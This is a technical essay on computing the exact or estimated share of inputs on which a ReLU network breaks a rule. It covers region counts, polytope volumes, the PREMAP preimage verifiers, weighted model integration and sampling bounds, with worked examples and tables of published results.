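Multiplying an inequality by a suitable power of two turns its coefficients into integers, which can be long. A 32-bit floating-point weight has 24 significant binary digits, so a product of two weights can have 48 and a product of three can have 72. Inequalities for the third layer contain products of three weights, which may not fit into the 64-bit integers that Normaliz and lrs start with. The volumes of different regions also tend to have different denominators, so adding millions of them requires the precautions that Normaliz takes in its signed sums.

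### The idealised network and the one that runs

The resulting fraction is exact for an idealised network that has the stored weights but never rounds. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) defines floating-point arithmetic as a set of rational numbers and a rounding rule. Converting the weights to fractions represents them exactly but leaves out the rounding rule, which a running network applies after nearly every operation.

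Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used this gap to find inputs that contradicted a verifier's robustness claims. The result of a floating-point sum can also depend on the order of additions. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that detect the order and precision of the operations and behave differently in different environments. The same weights can therefore have different violating shares on different machines.

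Rounding has little effect on the robustness guarantees of ordinary networks. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested three image classifiers that a verifier had analysed in exact arithmetic. Rounding could falsify some of the verifier's guarantees, but only for changes to the image of around 10^−6 or less. A search found no failures at the usual test distances, between 0.141 and 0.3. Murray then added a bias of a million to each neuron in the last hidden layer of one classifier and subtracted its effect from the output. This made the rounding errors about a million times larger and 24 of 9,549 guarantees false, while the accuracy hardly changed.

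Given a bound on the rounding error, the exact calculation also bounds the share of the box where the running network breaks the rule. In the example, the area where y is at least τ is 3(1−τ)²/8 for τ between 0 and 1. Suppose that rounding, including the rounding of the input, changes y by at most δ. The running network then breaks the rule wherever the exact y is at least 1/4 + δ, and never where it is below 1/4 − δ. For δ = 0.01, the share is between 20.5% and 21.7%. For δ = 10^−6, the limits differ by about one part in a million. Murray derives error bounds that hold for every input in a ball, and a large enough ball would contain the box.

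Even then, the share refers to real-valued inputs drawn uniformly from the box. If the inputs are images with 256 brightness levels, finding the exact share of bad images requires counting grid points, as LattE does, rather than computing a volume.

### How many regions there are

The running time is roughly the number of regions multiplied by the time for each, and the two grow for different reasons.

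For one hidden layer, let r(N,d) be the largest number of regions that N neurons can produce with d inputs. Each neuron contributes one hyperplane. The other N−1 hyperplanes cut the last one into at most r(N−1,d−1) pieces, and each piece splits one existing region in two. Therefore

r(N,d) = r(N−1,d) + r(N−1,d−1),

and the solution is

r(N,d) = C(N,0) + C(N,1) + … + C(N,d).

The two neurons in the example reach this maximum, which is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. For 50 neurons and five inputs, the maximum is 2,369,936, far below the 2^50 conceivable patterns. Ferlez and Shoukry (2020) note in *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* that the maximum grows like N^d/d! when d is fixed. Doubling the neurons to 100 multiplies it by about 33, to 79 million. With 50 neurons, doubling the inputs to ten raises it to 13.4 billion.

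Only hyperplanes that cross the box count towards N, so a small box can make the problem much easier. To test a first-layer neuron, a program can find the smallest and largest values of w·x + b on the box by choosing the endpoint of each coordinate's range that makes its term smallest or largest. If both values have the same sign, the neuron never switches inside the box. One of Xu and colleagues' networks has 20 neurons and two inputs, which allows up to 211 regions. It has 91 in the square where they trained it and eight in a smaller box inside that square.

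For several layers, multiplying the bounds for the individual layers gives a valid limit, but a very loose one. Gaines and Bi trained networks with five inputs and 16 neurons per layer, and listed the regions of the whole input space:

| Hidden layers | Upper bound | Average number of regions | Average facets per region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,885 | 6,885 | 9.02 |
| 2 | 47 million | 269,000 | 9.61 |
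| 3 | 3.3 × 10^11 | 1.78 million | 9.78 |
| 4 | 2.2 × 10^15 | 5.03 million | 9.80 |

Five million regions are manageable, but Gaines and Bi's network for predicting house prices in California has too many. It has only eight inputs and one hidden layer of 128 neurons, but by the formula, such a network can have about 1.5 trillion regions. They stopped the search after 8 million, or 0.0005% of that number.

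### The volume of each region

Gaines and Bi proved that the regions have at most 2d facets on average, however wide or deep the network is. The theorem covers the whole input space, so a region that reaches the edge of the box can gain up to 2d more facets. They also showed that, except for degenerate weights, at most d of the neurons' boundaries meet at a point, so the regions are usually simple polytopes.

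Lawrence's formula has one term per vertex, so it suits simple polytopes with few facets. By McMullen's bound, a five-dimensional region with ten facets has at most 42 vertices, and one with 20 facets has at most 272. At a millisecond per region, which seems realistic for so few terms, computing the volumes of the 2.4 million regions of a 50-neuron layer would take about 40 minutes. Finding the regions may well take longer, since each one requires solving many linear programs. Gaines and Bi needed up to twelve hours on 32 processors for their largest networks.

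With ten inputs, a region can have thousands of vertices. Even if each volume still took only a millisecond, 13.4 billion of them would take about 155 days on one processor.

In Gaines and Bi's experiments on real data, the regions that contained training examples tended to have more than 2d facets, so if the box surrounds typical inputs, its regions may be more complicated than the average region. They can still be much simpler than the worst case. Fan and colleagues trained a network with 40 hidden neurons on five medical features, and none of the regions they sampled had more than 22 facets.

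Networks without bias terms need a different method if the box contains the origin, because all the first-layer hyperplanes pass through the origin and a region can have a very degenerate vertex there. Cohen and Hickey's triangulation handles such vertices well and is also good for checking the other methods' results.

In floating-point arithmetic, Lawrence's formula also needs a new constant in f for each region, because a small region far from the plane f(x) = 0 would otherwise produce large terms.

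## What verifiers have done with exact volumes

Published verifiers have mostly proved that a network obeys a rule on at least a required share p of the permitted inputs, rather than calculating the share that violates it. They can do this without summing over every linear region, by finding non-overlapping polytopes that contain only inputs on which the network obeys the rule and that have a large enough total volume.

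*Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska, 2023) describes a verifier of this kind that uses exact volumes to make its final decision. The preimage of a permitted output is the set of inputs that lead to it, and a set of polytopes inside that preimage is an under-approximation of it.

### Polytopes that contain only good inputs

The polytopes come from linear bounds on the network. Suppose that a neuron receives a value h between l and u, where l is negative and u is positive. For any number α between 0 and 1,

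α·h ≤ ReLU(h) ≤ u(h − l)/(u − l).

Replacing every such neuron by one of these bounds, layer by layer, gives a linear bound on the output.

We can try this on the network y = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) − ReLU(x1 − x2) from the previous section, with the rule that y must stay below 1/4 on the unit square. Both neurons receive values between −1 and 1, so

y ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 − α(x1 − x2).

Every point where the right-hand side is below 1/4 satisfies the rule. These points form a triangle of area 1/8 when α = 0 and a quadrilateral of area 1/3 when α = 1. The program tunes α to make the polytope as large as possible.

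The true share of good inputs is 101/128, or 79%, so one polytope is not enough. The program splits the square, for example along the line x1 + x2 = 1, where the first neuron switches. Below the line, that neuron is off and y is never positive, so the whole triangle of area 1/2 is good. Above the line, the neuron's output is x1 + x2 − 1, and α = 0 gives a good strip of area 7/32. The total is 23/32, or about 72%. Two polytopes therefore prove that the network satisfies the rule on at least 70% of the square, although the network has four regions.

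The program can also halve a box along one input coordinate. This keeps the volume calculation easy because the new bound replaces an old one. With K conditions on the output, each polytope has at most 2d + K inequalities, however many times the program halves the box. Each split on a neuron, by contrast, adds an inequality.

### Sampling for the search, an exact volume for the decision

The search compares many volumes, which the program estimates from random points, 10,000 at a time in the experiments. It estimates how much of the preimage each polytope misses and splits the part with the largest gap. It also tunes α on sampled points. The number of points inside a polytope changes in jumps, so the program replaces the count with a smooth function that has a useful derivative. Zhang and colleagues chose sampling because exact volume programs are slow and poorly suited to this kind of tuning.

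A bad estimate at this stage wastes time but does no other harm. The linear bounds hold for every α between 0 and 1, so the polytopes contain only good inputs even if the program chose them badly. The decision then takes four steps:

1. Estimate the total volume of the polytopes.
2. If the estimate is below p times the volume of the input box, split again.
3. If the estimate reaches that target, calculate the volume exactly, and return True if the exact volume reaches it too.
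4. Otherwise keep splitting. If no neuron is left to split, the polytopes fill the whole preimage, so return False.

The third step makes True a proof. Suppose we ask whether the example network obeys its rule on at least 79% of the square. The true share is 78.906%, so the answer is no, and an exact volume shows this once the program has split on both neurons. An estimate from 10,000 random points in the square would reach 79% about two times in five, and a program that relied on it would then wrongly return True. Repeated tests make this error more likely, because the program makes a new estimate after every split and returns True the first time one reaches 79%.

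For the exact step, Zhang and colleagues used Qhull, together with the Parma Polyhedra Library to construct the polytopes. Qhull uses floating-point arithmetic, so its volumes can contain rounding errors. The linear bounds come from CROWN, a program that also rounds. The result is a proof only if all these rounding errors are small enough.

They probably are in the two published tests. In one, a network with 20 hidden neurons assigns points of the plane to four parking lots, and the claim is that the network is right on at least 95% of the first lot. Two polygons cover 95.2%, and the program found them in 0.94 seconds. In the other test, a network with 21 hidden neurons advises an aircraft on avoiding collisions. The claim is that the network correctly reports no conflict in at least 90% of a box of situations in which the aircraft are moving apart. Six polytopes cover 90.8%, and the program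 found them in 5.6 seconds.

The collision network has four inputs, but the test fixes one, the other aircraft's climb rate. The input box therefore has zero four-dimensional volume, so the volumes have to be three-dimensional. Recalculating six such volumes with exact fractions would take almost no time and remove Qhull's rounding from the argument.

### The exact step disappears

*PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a longer version of the work, adds over-approximations, which contain the whole preimage, and better rules for splitting. However, its printed algorithm no longer has the exact volume step. It returns True as soon as the estimated volume reaches the target, although the soundness proof in the appendix still refers to the exact volume. The journal version, *A Unifying PREiMage APproximation Framework for Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), prints the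 same algorithm. As printed, the algorithm can return True for a false claim, or False for a true one if the last estimate is too low.

The two papers together report four tests:

| Task | Varying inputs | Hidden neurons | Required share | Share reached | Polytopes | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 2 | 20 | 95% | 95.2% | 2 | 0.94 s |
| Collision avoidance | 3 | 21 | 90% | 90.8% | 6 | 5.6 s |
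| Cartpole | 4 | 128 | 90% | 90.0% | 11 | 12.1 s |
| Lunar lander | 8 | 128 | 90% | 90.0% | 120 | 429 s |

The times are for reaching the target and don't separately show how long computing an exact volume takes. The lunar lander and cartpole, in which a controller balances a pole on a cart, appear only in the later paper. Both reach 90.0% against a requirement of 90%, which leaves no visible margin for sampling error. With 10,000 points spread over the whole box, the standard error would be 0.3 percentage points. Sampling each part separately reduces this error but doesn't eliminate it.

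Computing exact volumes should have been feasible even for the lunar lander. It has eight inputs and three conditions on the output, so with input splits each polytope has at most 19 inequalities and, by McMullen's bound, at most 1,729 vertices. In 2020, finding the 7,724 vertices of the polytope rh-10-25 and applying Lawrence's formula took about four seconds. At that rate per vertex, 120 polytopes would add less than two minutes to a search that took seven minutes.

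The same tests suggest that splitting on inputs is better when exact volumes will be computed afterward. On one Cartpole problem, it produced 3 polytopes, while splitting on neurons produced 106. On a lunar lander problem, splitting on inputs produced 36 polytopes and splitting on neurons produced 134, although splitting on neurons was faster, taking 14 seconds instead of 35.

### Where an exact step would be impractical

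Exact volumes are much harder to calculate for image classifiers. The images in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, have 784 pixels, and no general program can calculate the volumes exactly if every pixel can vary. If an attacker can change only a patch of 4 × 4 pixels, the dimension falls to 16, but the calculation is still difficult. Each polytope starts with 32 inequalities for the pixels and nine for the ten classes, so it can have up to 17 million vertices. Ten splits on neurons raise that limit to 172 million. In the 2023 tests, the program found 678 polytopes for such a patch in 456 seconds and covered an estimated 38% of the preimage. Calculating the exact volumes of all 678 could take far longer than the search.

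A sampled coverage of 100% also needs careful interpretation. In one test on MNIST, every pixel could change by up to 0.04. The verifier α,β-CROWN, which tries to prove that no permitted change alters the classification, stopped without an answer after 267 seconds. In three seconds, Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska found two polytopes that covered 100% of the box, up to sampling error. If all 10,000 sampled points lie in the polytopes, up to about 0.03% of the box could still lie outside them, at 95% confidence, and that part could contain images that the network classifies wrongly. Linear programming can settle this without a volume calculation, by testing whether the linear bounds hold on the whole of each part. If they do, the polytopes cover the whole box.

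### The comparison with exact preimages

In 2020, Matoba and Fleuret published a method for computing the exact preimages of collision-avoidance networks. Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska ran it on nine of these networks, each with 21 hidden neurons, and on a parking network for comparison. The table gives averages, which for the parking network are over the four possible outputs.

| Networks | Exact: polytopes | Exact: time | Under-approximation: polytopes | Under-approximation: time | Estimated coverage |
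|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking, 20 neurons | 13 | 3,175 s | 4 | 0.7 s | 93.7% |
| Collision avoidance, 21 neurons | 131 | 6,363 s | 12 | 11.3 s | 91.0% |

On the collision networks, the under-approximation was 564 times as fast. It solves an easier problem because it stops after covering about 90% of the preimage. It also needs fewer polytopes because one polytope can extend over several linear regions.

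Most of the difference in time seems to have another cause. The exact method took 6,349 seconds on a network whose preimage has 49 polytopes and 6,328 seconds on one with 253, so its running time hardly depends on the number of pieces, but adding one neuron doubled it. We would expect this if the program tests every on/off pattern. At 3 milliseconds each, the 2^20 patterns of the parking network would take 3,146 seconds and the 2^21 patterns of a collision network 6,291 seconds, which is within about 1% of both measured times.

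Nearly all of those patterns are impossible. With three varying inputs, 21 neurons in one layer produce at most 1,562 regions. A program that walks from region to region and tests all 21 neighbours of each would make about 33,000 tests, which would take under two minutes at the same speed. The pieces are three-dimensional, so their volumes are easy to calculate. The exact share was therefore probably easy to compute for these networks, and the 564-fold gain is weak evidence of how much extra computation exactness requires.

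The advantage of an under-approximation is more convincing on larger networks. The Cartpole controller has four inputs and two hidden layers of 64 neurons. Its first layer alone can produce 679,121 regions, but 11 polytopes were enough to reach an estimated 90%.

### Weighted model integration

All of these tests treat every input in the box as equally likely. *Probabilistic ML Verification via Weighted Model Integration* (Morettin, Passerini and Sebastiani, 2024) allows other distributions and other kinds of model by turning the whole problem into a logical formula. Earlier researchers had similarly reduced the question to a counting problem, first for simple probabilistic programs and later for the fairness of small learned models.

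A ReLU becomes a pair of if-then statements. For the example network, the formula says that both inputs lie between 0 and 1 and that

- if x1 + x2 − 1 > 0, then z1 = x1 + x2 − 1, and otherwise z1 = 0;
- if x1 − x2 > 0, then z2 = x1 − x2, and otherwise z2 = 0;
- y = z1 − z2.

The rule adds the inequality y ≥ 1/4. A truth assignment makes each of the three inequalities true or false, so there are eight combinations. Two have no solutions, because y cannot reach 1/4 when the first neuron is off. The other six correspond to the pieces whose areas the previous section added up to check the total. The formula has five variables, but x1 and x2 determine the other three, so the pieces are flat in five dimensions and have zero volume there. A program therefore has to integrate over x1 and x2 alone.

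The weighted model integral of a formula is

Σ ∫ w(x) dx,

with one integral for each truth assignment that has solutions. The weight w is the probability density, up to a constant factor. To get the probability that the network breaks the rule, we divide the integral of the formula with y ≥ 1/4 added by the integral of the formula without it. If w is constant, this gives 27/128, as before. If w = x1 + x2, inputs near the corner (1,1) are the most likely. The two violating triangles then contribute 27/128 and 117/1024, and the probability rises from 21% to 333/1024, or about 33%.

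The formula can also include yes-or-no variables. In an example from Morettin and colleagues, x and y lie between 0 and 1, and a condition A can be true only if x + y ≤ 1. This allows three truth assignments to A and x + y ≤ 1. Two cover the same triangle, one with A true and one with A false, and the third covers the rest of the square. With the weights in the example, the integrals are 1/6, 1/24 and 1/3. Their sum is 13/24, so the probability of A is (1/6)/(13/24) = 4/13.

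The framework does not require a particular integrator, but the choice of integrator limits which densities can be used. Most exact solvers work with piecewise polynomial densities, and LattE can integrate a polynomial over a polytope. Sampling-based integrators also accept normal distributions and other densities, but they give only a statistical estimate. Using a polynomial of higher degree can save an exact solver time, because the time for one integral grows only polynomially with the degree, whereas approximating the same density with simpler pieces may take far more integrals.

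The richer formulas can take longer to compute than a sum over regions because they can require more integrals and make each one harder. Ten yes-or-no variables can produce up to 1,024 copies of each region. A density with different polynomials on different boxes divides the regions further. Some properties also raise the dimension. For example, testing whether a network's output increases with an input variable requires comparing the outputs at two points, which can double the number of variables.

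Morettin and colleagues use bounds on the values inside the model to rule out impossible cases early, and split the remaining search into separate problems. Both techniques made their prototype considerably faster. The team describes scaling to large systems as an open challenge.

### Boxes instead of polytopes

Some verifiers avoid computing the volumes of general polytopes. The simplest alternative is to keep halving boxes until each one is entirely good, entirely bad or too small to matter. The volume of a box is the product of its side lengths. If the inputs are independent, the probability of a box is the product of the probabilities that each input falls within its range, even when the inputs are normally distributed.

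This locates the boundary only approximately. If the square in the example is cut into 64 equal boxes, 12 of them break the rule everywhere, and the slanted edge of the violating area passes through three others. The violating share is therefore between 12/64 (18.8%) and 15/64 (23.4%). With 256 boxes, the edge passes through six, and the share is between 19.9% and 22.3%.

Halving the gap here doubled the number of undecided boxes. In dimension d, halving the gap multiplies that number by about 2^(d−1), or 128 for eight inputs. Splitting only the undecided boxes saves work in the interior but not along the boundary. In *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification*, Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues (2025) similarly criticize a 2025 method by Boetius and colleagues, which bounds preimages from inside and outside by dividing the input space. They think such methods scale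 poorly beyond low-dimensional data.

### Sampling with a confidence bound

Björklund and colleagues developed PREMAP2, a successor to PREMAP that splits on neurons and can handle convolutional networks. It was at least ten times as fast as PREMAP on control tasks, and on non-trivial patch attacks it completed three times as many cases within the time limit. PREMAP2 stops when the estimated volume of its polytopes reaches a chosen fraction of the preimage's estimated volume. It can also give a confidence interval for the volume and use non-uniform distributions.

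The paper describes its guarantees as "exact (not statistical)". This is true of the polytopes, since every input in an under-approximation obeys the rule apart from rounding errors, but the share they cover is a statistical estimate from random points.

A statistical guarantee can still be very strong. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, the estimate of a share is within ε of the truth with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of independent random points is at least

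ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For an error of at most one percentage point with 95% confidence, 18,445 points are enough. Reducing the chance of a larger error to one in a million takes only 72,544 points, in any dimension. If the program tests its estimate up to 1,000 times, it can divide δ by 1,000, which raises the number to about 107,000 points per test.

A confidence interval for the polytopes' share should also use points that were not used to tune the linear bounds. PREMAP2's stopping rule reuses the tuning points, so its estimate is likely to be slightly too high, much as a model's accuracy on its training data is.

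If we only want the share, we could run the network on the random points and count how often it breaks the rule, without constructing polytopes. The polytopes are useful because they identify particular inputs as safe, so a system could check whether a new input lies in one of them before relying on the network.

Sampling requires many points to show that the violating share is tiny. Showing with 95% confidence that it is below one in a billion takes about three billion random points, all of which must obey the rule. Exact volumes can prove the same bound with certainty if the network has few enough regions, and the calculation takes no longer when the share is small.
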